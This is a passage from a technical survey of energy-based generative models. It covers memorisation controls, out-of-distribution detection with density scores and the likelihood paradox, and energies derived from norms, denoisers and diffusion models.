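In the cell example, the squared-energy penalty prevents memorisation by limiting high energies, which a floor can't do. With the penalty's strength α set to 1 and exact samples from the model, the energy of the other cells settles at 0.5, where the penalty's resistance, which grows with the energy, matches the upward push. The training cells settle near −0.47, and their combined share of the probability stays at 2.6%. Adding a floor at zero lowers that share to 1.6%. With the floor alone, it goes to 100%.

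This may be why Lee and colleagues keep the penalty, which they include to prevent divergence, although their energy is already bounded from below. The bound stops the energy from diverging downward but not upward. However, *M-EBM* (2023) reports that the penalty fails when the energy is computed from a classifier's outputs, and stabilises training by adding a separate output for the energy and applying the penalty to that.

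The penalty controls the numbers that the network outputs, but because of how practitioners sample, it has much less control over how sharply peaked the sampled distribution is. For CIFAR-10, Du and Mordatch multiply the energy's gradient by 10 at each Langevin step and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The standard update pairs noise of that size with a multiplier of 0.0000125. Ignoring their clipping of large gradients, the chains therefore behave as if the energy were 800,000 times larger. A floor at zero has the same weakness, since multiplying the energy by any positive number leaves the floor at zero.

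Spectral normalization limits how narrow the peaks can be. If the energy changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, an image at distance 0.1 from a training image has energy at most 0.1 higher, and so at least 90% of the training image's density. The limit is weaker if the energy can change faster. Deep networks can have a much larger Lipschitz constant (the maximum change per unit of distance), and the sampler's multiplier increases it further. A transformer model from 2026 works without spectral normalization. A gradient penalty is a softer alternative that adds a term to the loss for the size of the energy's slope with respect to the input. Du and Mordatch tried one with little success and thought it reduced the model's capacity.

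Early stopping can reduce overfitting without changing the energy. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2017) describes networks that assign an energy to each candidate answer for a given input. These networks overfit easily because the energy is so expressive. Keeping the version that did best on development data reduced the overfitting, and a large energy network stopped early often performed better than a small one.

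In generative models, it is less clear what problem early stopping solves. *Exponential Tilting of Generative Models* (2020) trains an EBM on the latent space of another generative model, and uses "overfitting" to mean that training examples have much lower energy than the model's samples and the samples get worse. Energy regularisation and gradient clipping did not help, so training ended when sample quality fell, after 200 steps for some models and 1,000 for others. Du and Mordatch watch for the same energy gap, but attribute it to a failure of the sampler, which can no longer reach low energies. They note that more sampling steps allow training to continue.

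*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) studies an energy-based model simple enough to analyse mathematically. When the Markov chains lag behind the changing energy, the model's distance from the true distribution falls almost to its best value, then rises and settles at a higher level. Stopping at the right moment avoids the rise, but early stopping gives no benefit in this model when the chains keep up. Much of what practitioners call overfitting in EBMs may therefore come from bad sampling, which a lower bound on the energy would not fix.

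Memorisation can also develop without a sampler in the training loop. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from corrupted data and need no negative samples. According to *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026), they still memorise late in training, and early stopping can prevent this. In the paper's experiments with an image network, error was lowest at a single stopping time.

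### Evidence from trained models

Du and Mordatch's 2019 model is a useful test of whether unbounded energies generally lead to overfitting, because its network outputs the energy as a single unrestricted number. They trained it with spectral normalization, the squared-energy penalty at α = 1, clipped gradients and 60 Langevin steps per update. The energy histograms for CIFAR-10 training and test images were almost identical, whereas overfitting by assigning ever lower energies to the training points should have given the training images much lower energies than the test images. The generated images also differed from their nearest training images, and the sampler produced varied completions when it filled in the masked half of an image.

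This counts against the idea that a model needs a lower bound on its energy to avoid memorising. It doesn't show what would have happened without the other controls, and it can't rule out manifold overfitting, which leaves training and test energies similar.

They estimated a lower and an upper bound on the log-likelihood of handwritten digits for penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 10, and concluded that the exact value mattered little. The evidence for this is limited because the bounds are wide, for example 1,519 to 2,370 at 0.01 and 1,925 to 2,218 at 0.1, and the paper lists identical figures for 1 and 10.

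The detection experiment compared the EBM with PixelCNN++, which models an image pixel by pixel, and Glow, which transforms images into simple noise through invertible steps. All three were trained on CIFAR-10, and each model's density was used as the detection score. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of OOD image.

| OOD images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
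| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Single colour | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Uniform noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The EBM had the best average, although it did worse than chance on textures and single colours, and every model's average was raised by a perfect score on noise. Du and Mordatch also found that detection improved during training. They give two likely reasons for the EBM's lead, neither of which involves a bound on the energy. Negative samples remove low-energy regions where there are no data, and the network can use the whole image when it assigns an energy.

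Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, come closest to directly comparing energies with and without a lower bound. They start each sampling chain from a training example altered with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. They use this method to train both an ordinary network that outputs a single number and an energy defined as an autoencoder's rebuilding error, which cannot fall below zero. But the two energies also differ in architecture, so differences in their results cannot be attributed to the bound. Yoon and colleagues write that the reason for EBMs' strong detection "has not been formally analyzed", and they too consider the negative samples a probable factor. They say that methods that sample only close to the training data detect less well because they cover the input space poorly.

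A direct test would train the same network with and without a softplus on its output, keep the sampler and all other controls the same, and compare the energies of training and test images. No published experiment appears to have changed only the bound, so the claim that it prevents overfitting is supported only by argument.

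## Why high density need not mean familiar

In Du and Mordatch's detection experiment, PixelCNN++ and Glow both gave images of house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues had already found the same reversal in several kinds of model and for many pairs of datasets (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). In an energy-based model, lower energy always means higher density, so most explanations of the reversal apply to these models too.

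### House numbers in a model of photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a reduced version of Glow on CIFAR-10, then computed its likelihood for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and for the house numbers of SVHN. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and SVHN images 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values the difference adds up to about 2,290 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the model gives a typical house number about e^2290 times the density of a typical photograph. Even the training photographs, at 3.386 bits, had lower likelihoods on average than the house numbers.

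A Glow trained on clothing images (FashionMNIST) assigned handwritten digits a higher density than unseen clothing, at 1.833 bits against 2.958. The reversal also appeared with models trained on faces and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and in two other types of model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. It does not hold in both directions, since a Glow trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits.

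Glow computes an image's log-density by adding the log-density of the transformed image under a Gaussian to the logarithm of how much the transformation stretches volume at that image. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first term and much higher on the second. To test whether the second term caused the higher density of house numbers, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches volume equally everywhere, but it still gave house numbers higher density than photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing, and the gap was present throughout training, so early stopping could not have prevented it.

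Nalisnick and colleagues base their explanation on the variance of the pixels. Near a minimum, an energy is roughly quadratic, so the average energy of a dataset centred there grows with the dataset's variance. The house numbers in SVHN have almost the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the constant-volume model, this approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the trained weights are. It also predicts that moving pixels towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood of any image, and it did for both datasets. The approximation is crude, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge, and the prediction that holds for any weights does not extend to the ordinary Glow.

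### Dense places that samples never reach

The reversal can occur even when the model is exactly right. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, with energy ½‖x‖². The centre has energy 0. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squared Gaussian values, each averaging 1, so the energy averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 39. The log-density at the centre is therefore about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. Yet samples typically lie about 55.4 units from the centre, and the probability of one falling within 50 units is below 10^−13.

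In a 3072-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at distance r from the mean is proportional to exp(−r²/2), and the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to r^3071. The probability in the shell is proportional to their product, which peaks at r = √3071, about 55.4. The region that holds nearly all the probability is called the typical set, and in high dimensions it can exclude the densest point, which here is the mean.

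A detector that accepts 95% of samples from this Gaussian has its threshold near an energy of 1,600. It accepts the centre and any input drawn from a Gaussian with half the standard deviation, since such inputs have energies of about 384. A two-sided test would flag both because it also rejects energies that are too low.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. The origin of the Gaussian is highly atypical when measured by its distance from the centre, but typical when measured by the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly all samples. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has an energy of exactly 1,536, so a two-sided energy test accepts it, but its average coordinate of 1 is about 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0.

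### Simple images and low-level features

An identity that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem makes the role of simplicity precise. Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q that of the outliers, and p the model. Then

(average energy under Q) − (average energy under P) = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

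H is the entropy, which is low when the images are few or simple. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Detection works on average if the left side is positive. When the model fits perfectly, KL(P‖p) is zero, but the left side is still negative if the outliers' entropy H(Q) is lower than H(P) by more than KL(Q‖p). For the Gaussian with half the standard deviation, H(Q) − H(P) is −2,129 and KL(Q‖p) is 977. Their sum is −1,152, which equals the difference between the energies, 384 − 1,536.

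Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. A real detector can't add noise only to the outliers, since it doesn't know which inputs they are. Kim and Yoon also compared several corrections on one type of flow, an invertible model with exact densities. The table gives AUROC, with the training data named first in each pair.

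| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA faces | FashionMNIST / MNIST | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.979 |
| Corrected for image complexity | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.341 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.969 |
| Ratio to a second model's likelihood | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood after similarity-scaled noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
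| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

The complexity, typicality and ratio scores all fix the failure on house numbers, but each does much worse than plain likelihood on at least one other pair of datasets. The flow detects digits fairly well after training on clothing, where Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow failed, so whether the reversal occurs depends on the model as well as on the images.

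Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to every input, and adds more when a network pretrained on ImageNet scores the input as less similar to the training images. The method works on all four pairs, but the similarity score alone does at least as well on each, and Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat it. Their method still works when they discard the image and give the flow only the scaled noise. The flow then just measures the size of the noise, so all the information about the image comes from the similarity score.

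A third explanation is that density models learn local regularities that nearly all natural images share, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, tested this on EBMs trained on FashionMNIST. They averaged images of random noise over blocks of different sizes and scaled the results back up, so that larger blocks gave smoother images. Although none of the images showed an object, EBMs trained without labels assigned higher density to the smoother ones. An EBM trained with class labels was not affected. They also altered clothing images step by step to raise their density. The garments became almost indistinguishable when the model was trained without labels, but mostly remained recognisable when it was trained with them.

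### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, make a more basic objection. One can describe the same input in different coordinates, for example by its horizontal and vertical position or by its distance and direction from the origin. As long as the change is invertible, no information is lost, so it should not affect whether the input is an outlier. But it does affect the density, because stretching a region spreads the same probability over more volume. If f is the change of coordinates in one dimension, the energy becomes

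E_new(f(x)) = E(x) + log |f′(x)|.

Suppose a positive measurement x has density exp(−x), so its energy is x. The value 0.25 then has density 0.779 and the value 2 has density 0.135. If we record log x instead, the density becomes x · exp(−x), which is 0.195 for the first value and 0.271 for the second. Their energies change from 0.25 and 2 to 1.64 and 1.31, so the second value now has the lower energy. If we record 1 − exp(−x), the density is uniform and all values have the same energy.

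As Li, Lu and colleagues point out, the density ratio that an ideal detector would use does not have this problem, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) also prove, in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that energy does as well as the ratio when outliers are uniform. But whether outliers are uniform depends on the coordinates, since outliers spread evenly over x are not spread evenly over log x. Choosing coordinates for a density detector therefore means assuming something about where outliers will fall.

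A defender of density can define an outlier as a point outside the support of the data, the region where the true density is positive. An invertible, smooth change of coordinates with finite, non-zero stretching keeps zero density at zero and positive density positive, so the objection doesn't affect this definition. If house numbers lie entirely outside the support of CIFAR-10, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and a perfect model would detect them, however simple they are. On this definition, the result of Nalisnick and colleagues comes from an error in the fitted models.

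The reply has less force for trained models, because this error barely lowers the likelihood. Consider a mixture that samples from Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model 99.9% of the time and from their SVHN model the rest of the time. Its negative log-likelihood on photographs is roughly 7,400 nats, only about 0.001 nats higher than the CIFAR-10 model's. The SVHN model gives house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, and the 0.1% weight lowers their log-density by only 6.9 nats, so the mixture still gives house numbers a log-density about 2,990 nats higher than photographs. Yet only about one in a thousand of its samples would show a house number. The definition also can't serve directly as a test for a model with finite energies, because such a model gives every input positive density. Under a Gaussian, whose support is the whole space, no input would count as an outlier.

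### What an energy floor can do about it

If the energy can't fall below zero and a photograph has energy m, a simple image can have at most exp(m) times the photograph's density. The Gaussian energy ½‖x‖² is also bounded below by zero, but with m near 1,536 this limit is too large to be useful. If training has lowered the photographs' energies to 0.02, no input can have a density more than about 2% higher than theirs.

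A smaller gap doesn't improve the ranking. If all the photographs have energy 0.02 and all the single-colour images have energy 0, the AUROC is 0, just as it would be with a gap of 1,500. The two-sided test also fails when the data's energies are close to the lower bound, because no input can have an energy much lower than theirs. For the model to detect the simple images, training must give them higher energy than the data, for example through negative samples that land on them, which is the idea behind the normalised autoencoder.

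Whether the energy has a lower bound also depends on the coordinates. If x is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, its energy is constant. The energy of y = x² has no lower bound, because the density of y is 1/(2√y), which grows without limit as y approaches 0.

### Energy-based models against other density models

Elflein and colleagues ran their smoothness test as part of a broader comparison of EBMs with a normalizing flow (Glow for images) and with an energy score from an ordinary classifier. They trained the EBMs in three ways. Contrastive divergence used a replay buffer and 100 Langevin steps per update, because training with 20 steps diverged. Sliced score matching fits the slope of the log-density along random directions, so it needs neither Z nor negative samples. VERA takes its negative samples from a generator network.

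Elflein and colleagues used two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive, and held out one class from the first and two from the second as outliers. They trained the image models on CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST. They also tested artificial outliers, namely noise, constant inputs and images with values far outside the usual range.

They measured average precision, with in-distribution inputs as the positive class. With equal numbers of in-distribution inputs and outliers, a perfect ranking scores 100%, a random one about 50% and a completely reversed one about 31%. The table gives their results for the natural outliers.

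| Training data | Outliers | Flow | Contrastive divergence | Score matching | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 74.7 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 63.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 67.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 31.6 | 60.7 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 50.2 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 62.2 | 50.5 | 59.0 | 78.1 |
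| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 49.0 | 31.7 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 93.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 76.2 |
| Segment | Held-out class | 99.1 | 98.2 | 79.4 | 94.6 |
| Sensorless Drive | Held-out classes | 94.4 | 72.8 | 67.1 | 45.7 |

The flow beats all three EBMs in five of the ten rows, including both tabular ones. Elflein and colleagues report that, averaged over all their tests, contrastive divergence did 11.9% better than the flow, VERA did 4.3% better, and score matching did 4.3% worse. These are relative changes, so a test on which the flow does very badly, such as SVHN, has a large effect on the average. All three methods did 36% to 63% better than the classifier's energy score.

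The SVHN result for contrastive divergence varied by about 25 points between runs. Elflein and colleagues also selected their models using validation images from some of the same outlier datasets, which probably inflates the results. In his master's thesis on the same work, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), Elflein likewise concludes that plain EBMs are not inherently better detectors than other density models.

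Adding a classification loss, which uses labels, improved detection of natural outliers by about 30% on average, mostly on FashionMNIST and the tabular data. On CIFAR-10 the change ranged from −11% to +7%. Detection of artificial outliers got worse by about 12%. When the classification loss was weighted heavily, the density grew exponentially with distance from the training data, so the energy kept falling. An energy floor would eventually stop that fall, but distant inputs could still end up with lower energy than the training data.

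Training the EBM on features from a labelled classifier instead of on pixels improved detection of natural outliers by 54% on average and of artificial ones by 11%. With contrastive divergence, the score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 60.7 to 97.4, and against CIFAR-100 from 50.5 to 77.9.

Elflein and colleagues also found gains without labels, by inserting bottlenecks that shrink the network's features to a fifth of their size after each block. They report average gains on natural outliers for every training method, ranging from 2% to 68%, but individual results are mixed. With contrastive divergence on CIFAR-10, a bottleneck of this size raised the SVHN score from 60.7 to 78.0 but lowered the score for scenes from 54.4 to 43.8 and for textures from 76.2 to 63.5. An architecture that discards details helps only if it keeps those that distinguish the outliers.

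### Densities of features

Järve and colleagues also used features instead of pixels, training a diffusion model on the features that a classifier network computes for its training images and deriving densities from it. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.873 for outliers that resemble the training data and 0.917 for clearly different ones, compared with 0.906 and 0.935 for the best of six established methods. For SVHN alone the AUROC was 0.933, which suggests that the house-number failure comes largely from modelling pixels.

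The densities did much worse on ImageNet-200, a dataset of photographs in 200 classes. Their AUROCs were 0.522 and 0.638, against 0.837 and 0.939 for the best competitors. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for this dataset.

On CIFAR-10, their diffusion model detected outliers much better than simpler density estimators did. But Li, Lu and colleagues found that a better density model can be a worse detector. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to ImageNet features, then made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariance with the identity matrix in steps, and detection improved at each one. As flows trained on images of faces fit their data better, they first got better at detecting CIFAR-10 images and then got worse. The effect of a better fit therefore seems to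 depend on the data and the outliers, so likelihood on familiar data is an unreliable guide for choosing a detector.

### Geometry instead of density

In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) score inputs without using density. They add noise to an image at ten strengths and use a diffusion model to predict the noise. They then compute the total squared size of the predictions and their total squared change from one noise level to the next. They call both numbers energies, although neither defines a probability density. An input's score is the distance between its two energies and those of about 100 reference images of the familiar kind. They use the same diffusion model, trained on faces, for every dataset.

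Across twelve pairs of datasets, the AUROC averaged 0.937, compared with 0.479 for Du and Mordatch's EBM, 0.543 for VAEBM, which combines an EBM with a variational autoencoder, and 0.580 for a plain likelihood score. This comparison is unfair to the other methods because it uses versions trained on CIFAR-10 even where the familiar data are house numbers or faces. Li, Qin and colleagues also report results for versions trained on those datasets. Using the version trained on each pair's familiar data raises the averages to about 0.55, 0.65 and 0.71, still far below 0.937.

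The evidence that geometry itself makes the difference is weaker. On the same diffusion model, distance-based scores reached an average AUROC of 0.850 over four dataset pairs, compared with 0.839 for a density score. The density score used six features, and one distance-based score using the same six did slightly worse. The method also fails when outliers resemble the familiar data, with an AUROC of 0.547 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

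### The question that a density answers

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a density describes how common an input is under the training distribution, while a detector should estimate how likely it is that the input came from somewhere else. Their paper mostly concerns classifier scores, but they extend the criticism to generative models with a small example. The familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the outliers follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. If the model is a Gaussian with mean μ, then μ = 0 fits the data perfectly. The energy then ranks inputs by their distance from zero, so −2 and 2 get the same energy, and the AUROC is 0.855. As μ goes to −∞, the fit becomes arbitrarily bad, but the AUROC rises to 0.921. This is because the energy now ranks inputs from smallest to largest, which is the best possible order for these outliers.

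If the outliers had been centred at −2, the second model would have ranked almost all of them as less suspicious than the data. Without information about the outliers, the perfect fit is the safer choice here, because its AUROC is 0.855 whichever side the outliers are on.

Their second argument is that how much detail a model should keep depends on what its user counts as an outlier. Suppose the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A model that has learned the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog one hundredth of a typical cat's probability, so dogs look far more like outliers than cats do. A model that distinguished only dogs from cats would describe the data less closely but be more useful for detecting other animals.

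## Squared-norm and denoising energies

Some models whose energy cannot fall below zero use the squared length of the network's output vector as the energy. Others use the length of the difference between an image and the network's denoised version of it. Newer models use the same kind of network but derive the energy in other ways that give it no fixed lower bound.

### Length for the density, direction for a representation

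The contrastive latent-variable model of Lee and colleagues uses both the length and the direction of the output vector f(x). A second network, the encoder, learns a representation of images by contrastive learning. It maps two randomly altered versions of the same image, for example cropped or recoloured, to similar vectors, and different images to dissimilar ones. Each vector is rescaled to length 1 and written z. The energy of an image together with a representation is

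E(x, z) = ½‖f(x)‖² − β · g(f(x)/‖f(x)‖) · z,

where g is a small network that turns the direction of f(x) into another vector of length 1, and β sets the weight of the second term. The energy is low when f(x) is short and its direction predicts z.

The energy of the image alone is the negative logarithm of the integral of exp(−E(x, z)) over all vectors z of length 1. The integral of exp(β g · z) is the same for every g of length 1, because rotating g only rotates the sphere of possible z. The energy of x is therefore ½‖f(x)‖² plus a constant that is the same for every image. The length of f(x) determines the density of the image, and its direction determines which representations are likely for that image.

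Each training step needs a training image x with its vector z, and a negative sample x′ from 60 Langevin steps. The energy network minimises the average of

E(x, z) − E(x′) + α(E(x)² + E(x′)²).

This shortens f at the training images, lengthens it at the negative samples and turns its direction at the training images towards z. The last term is Du and Mordatch's penalty on squared energies. The encoder minimises the average of

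−log [exp(z · z⁺/τ) / (exp(z · z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z · z⁻/τ))],

where z⁺ comes from another altered version of the same image and τ is a temperature. The vectors z⁻ come from other images and from the directions that the energy network gives its own negative samples.

On CIFAR-10, the same network without the contrastive part reached an FID of 23.50 after 38 hours on one graphics card. With the contrastive part it reached 15.27 in 41 hours. A larger version that sees each image at three resolutions reached 8.61 in 133 hours. The best earlier EBM in the comparison had 9.58, and a strong generative adversarial network had 2.92.

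The out-of-distribution detection test uses the model with an FID of 15.27, not the one with 8.61. It scores each test image by the joint energy of the image and the z that the encoder produces for it. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| Model | SVHN | Textures | Blends of CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Mordatch's EBM | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
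| VAEBM | 0.83 | – | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Improved contrastive divergence | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.83 | – |
| Contrastive latent-variable model | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.772 |

Improved contrastive divergence, a 2021 training method, also alters images at random during sampling. It does clearly better than the contrastive latent-variable model on CIFAR-100, but worse on the other three datasets on which both were tested.

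It is unclear how much of the lead over Du and Mordatch comes from the squared norm. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller network for half as many updates and varied β. The AUROC on SVHN was 0.853 with β = 0, which leaves only the squared norm, 0.872 with β = 0.01, the value in the main model, and 0.756 with β = 0.1. The squared norm therefore accounts for most of the small model's performance. But none of these versions had an energy without a lower bound, and the altered images in the sampler could account for much of the lead.

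The direction term is also tiny. Both of its vectors have length 1, so at β = 0.01 it lies between −0.01 and 0.01. It can reverse the order of two images only if their values of ½‖f(x)‖² differ by less than 0.02. It lowers the detection score's lower bound from 0 to −0.01.

A drawback of the energy ½‖f(x)‖² is that f(x) has no direction for an image at the minimum energy, where f(x) is zero. Near the minimum, small changes in f(x) can change its direction a lot. If f(x) has length 0.1, which is an energy of 0.005, a perpendicular change of 0.1 turns it by 45 degrees.

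### The denoising residual as an energy

Diffusion models train a network f(x, t) to recover a clean image from a noisy image x, for many noise levels t. Let σ(t) be the variance of the noise at level t, and p_t the density of the noisy images. The best possible prediction is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x, and for Gaussian noise it satisfies Tweedie's formula:

∇ₓ log p_t(x) = −(x − f(x, t))/σ(t).

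The network therefore supplies the slope that a sampler needs, without any energy or partition function.

A set of slopes belongs to an energy only if adding up the slopes along every route between two images gives the same total. Aarts and colleagues found that the slopes learned by an ordinary diffusion model generally include a part that breaks this rule. Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025) measured the violation in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* and found that well-trained image networks nearly obey the rule except at noise levels close to zero, which are the levels that matter for scoring clean images.

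The alternative is to compute an energy and differentiate it. Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2023), in *Memory in Plain Sight*, a survey of diffusion models and associative memories, write out this form:

E(x, t) = ‖x − f(x, t)‖² / 2σ(t).

This energy is zero where the network returns its input unchanged and positive everywhere else. To find its slope, let r = x − f(x, t) be the residual and let J be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the input x. The derivative of r is I − J, where I is the identity matrix, so the chain rule gives

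∇ₓE = (I − J)ᵀr/σ(t) = r/σ(t) − Jᵀr/σ(t).

The usual denoising network uses r/σ(t) and omits Jᵀr/σ(t). With both terms, the slopes always belong to an energy.

The omitted term can be nearly as large as the one that remains. Suppose the clean data are drawn from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and the noise has variance 0.01. The noisy data have variance 1.01, so the correct energy is x²/2.02, with slope 0.990x. The best denoiser is f(x) = x/1.01, or 0.990x. Its residual is 0.0099x, and dividing that by the noise variance gives the correct slope. But J is 0.990, so the extra term cancels 99% of this slope, and the slope of the residual energy is only 0.0098x. For the residual energy to have the correct slope, the denoiser would have to be f(x) = 0.900x, which denoises less well.

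A network that denoises well differs from one whose residual is a good energy. The residual of an ordinary denoiser is nearly flat in directions along which the data vary, because the denoiser's derivative J is close to 1 there. It rises steeply in directions that lead away from the data, where the denoiser removes almost any displacement. Used as a detection score, the residual mostly measures an input's distance from the surface that holds the data, and depends little on density along that surface.

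The network can learn the right f if training fits the gradient of the energy itself. Salimans and Ho (2021), in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?*, compared such models with networks that output the gradient directly. Earlier practical evidence had favoured the direct networks, but they found that energy models can do just as well if the two have a comparable structure.

Later results are less favourable. Thornton and colleagues trained an energy model with the ordinary denoising loss and got an FID of 6.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.21 for a network that outputs the denoised image directly. Both used 35 network evaluations per sample. Thornton and colleagues credit the 2021 result to a careful choice of architecture, which may explain why the later result is worse.

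### A denoising autoencoder as a detector

Zeng (2023), in *How to Construct Energy for Images?*, uses a residual of this kind to detect OOD images. The energy of a clean image x is

U(x) = ‖x − f(x + noise)‖² / 2σ²,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and f is a denoising autoencoder. The energy measures how badly the network restores an image after someone has added noise to it. It cannot fall below zero, and reaches zero only if the network restores the image exactly.

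Zeng calls this the texture energy. A second, "semantic" energy applies the same formula to images decoded from the autoencoder's compressed code. Generation starts with 35 Langevin steps on the code, which settle the rough content. Another 100 steps on the pixels then add detail. Training combines ordinary denoising with maximum likelihood, so it raises both energies on negative samples. On CIFAR-10 the model reached an FID of 21.24.

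The detector uses only the texture energy, with σ = 0.05. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.99 for house numbers, 0.99 for blends of CIFAR-10 images and 0.86 for faces, but only 0.62 for CIFAR-100. Its AUROC for blends is far above the contrastive latent-variable model's 0.725, but its AUROC for CIFAR-100 is no better than VAEBM's.

Zeng attributes the drop to how similar CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are. Similarity can't be the whole reason, since improved contrastive divergence reached 0.83 on the same pair without labels, and a model in Zeng's comparison that used labels reached 0.91. The choice of score may matter more. Photographs of different objects have similar textures, so a network that has learned to restore one set probably restores the other about as well. The semantic energy might respond to the objects, but the test doesn't use it.

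### Energies distilled from a denoiser

The more recent models aim at the sample quality of diffusion models and add an energy to them. Thornton and colleagues begin with a trained denoiser, the teacher, and make a copy h of it. From the copy they build a single number,

F(x, t) = h(x, t) · x, with slope ∇ₓF = h(x, t) + Jᵀx,

where J now holds the derivatives of h. The energy is a multiple of ‖x‖² minus a multiple of F. Since F can be positive or negative and of any size, the energy has no built-in floor or ceiling.

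Training fits the energy's slope to the teacher's prediction instead of to the clean image. The prediction is a steadier target because it averages over the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. This lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 6.17 to 3.01, close to the teacher's 2.21. On faces the gain was small, from 2.87 to 2.60. The experiments cover generation, combining several models, and sampling at low temperature, but not out-of-distribution detection.

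### Equilibrium Matching

Diffusion models need to know how noisy their input is. The model of Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, does not. It mixes a training image x with Gaussian noise ε to form γx + (1 − γ)ε, with γ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to output

(ε − x) · c(γ), where c(1) = 0.

The network does not take γ as an input. Its target points from the image towards the noise and shrinks to zero at the image, so training images become resting points. Samples are generated by gradient descent, starting from noise. In flow matching, the network instead learns the velocity that carries noise to data, and it takes the time as an input. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the model without γ reached an FID of 1.90, against 2.06 for a flow-matching model of the same size and architecture.

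This version outputs slopes that only approximately match those of an energy, so it has no energy value to bound. Wang and Du also describe two variants with an explicit energy, which they use mainly as a diagnostic. One, x · f(x), is unbounded above and below. The other, −½‖f(x)‖², is at most zero but has no lower bound. Its sign is the reverse of the energy used by Lee and colleagues, so images with the longest output vectors have the lowest energy. Its unnormalised density is at least 1 everywhere, so its partition function is infinite on an unbounded input space. This does not affect sampling, because gradient descent doesn't need the partition function.

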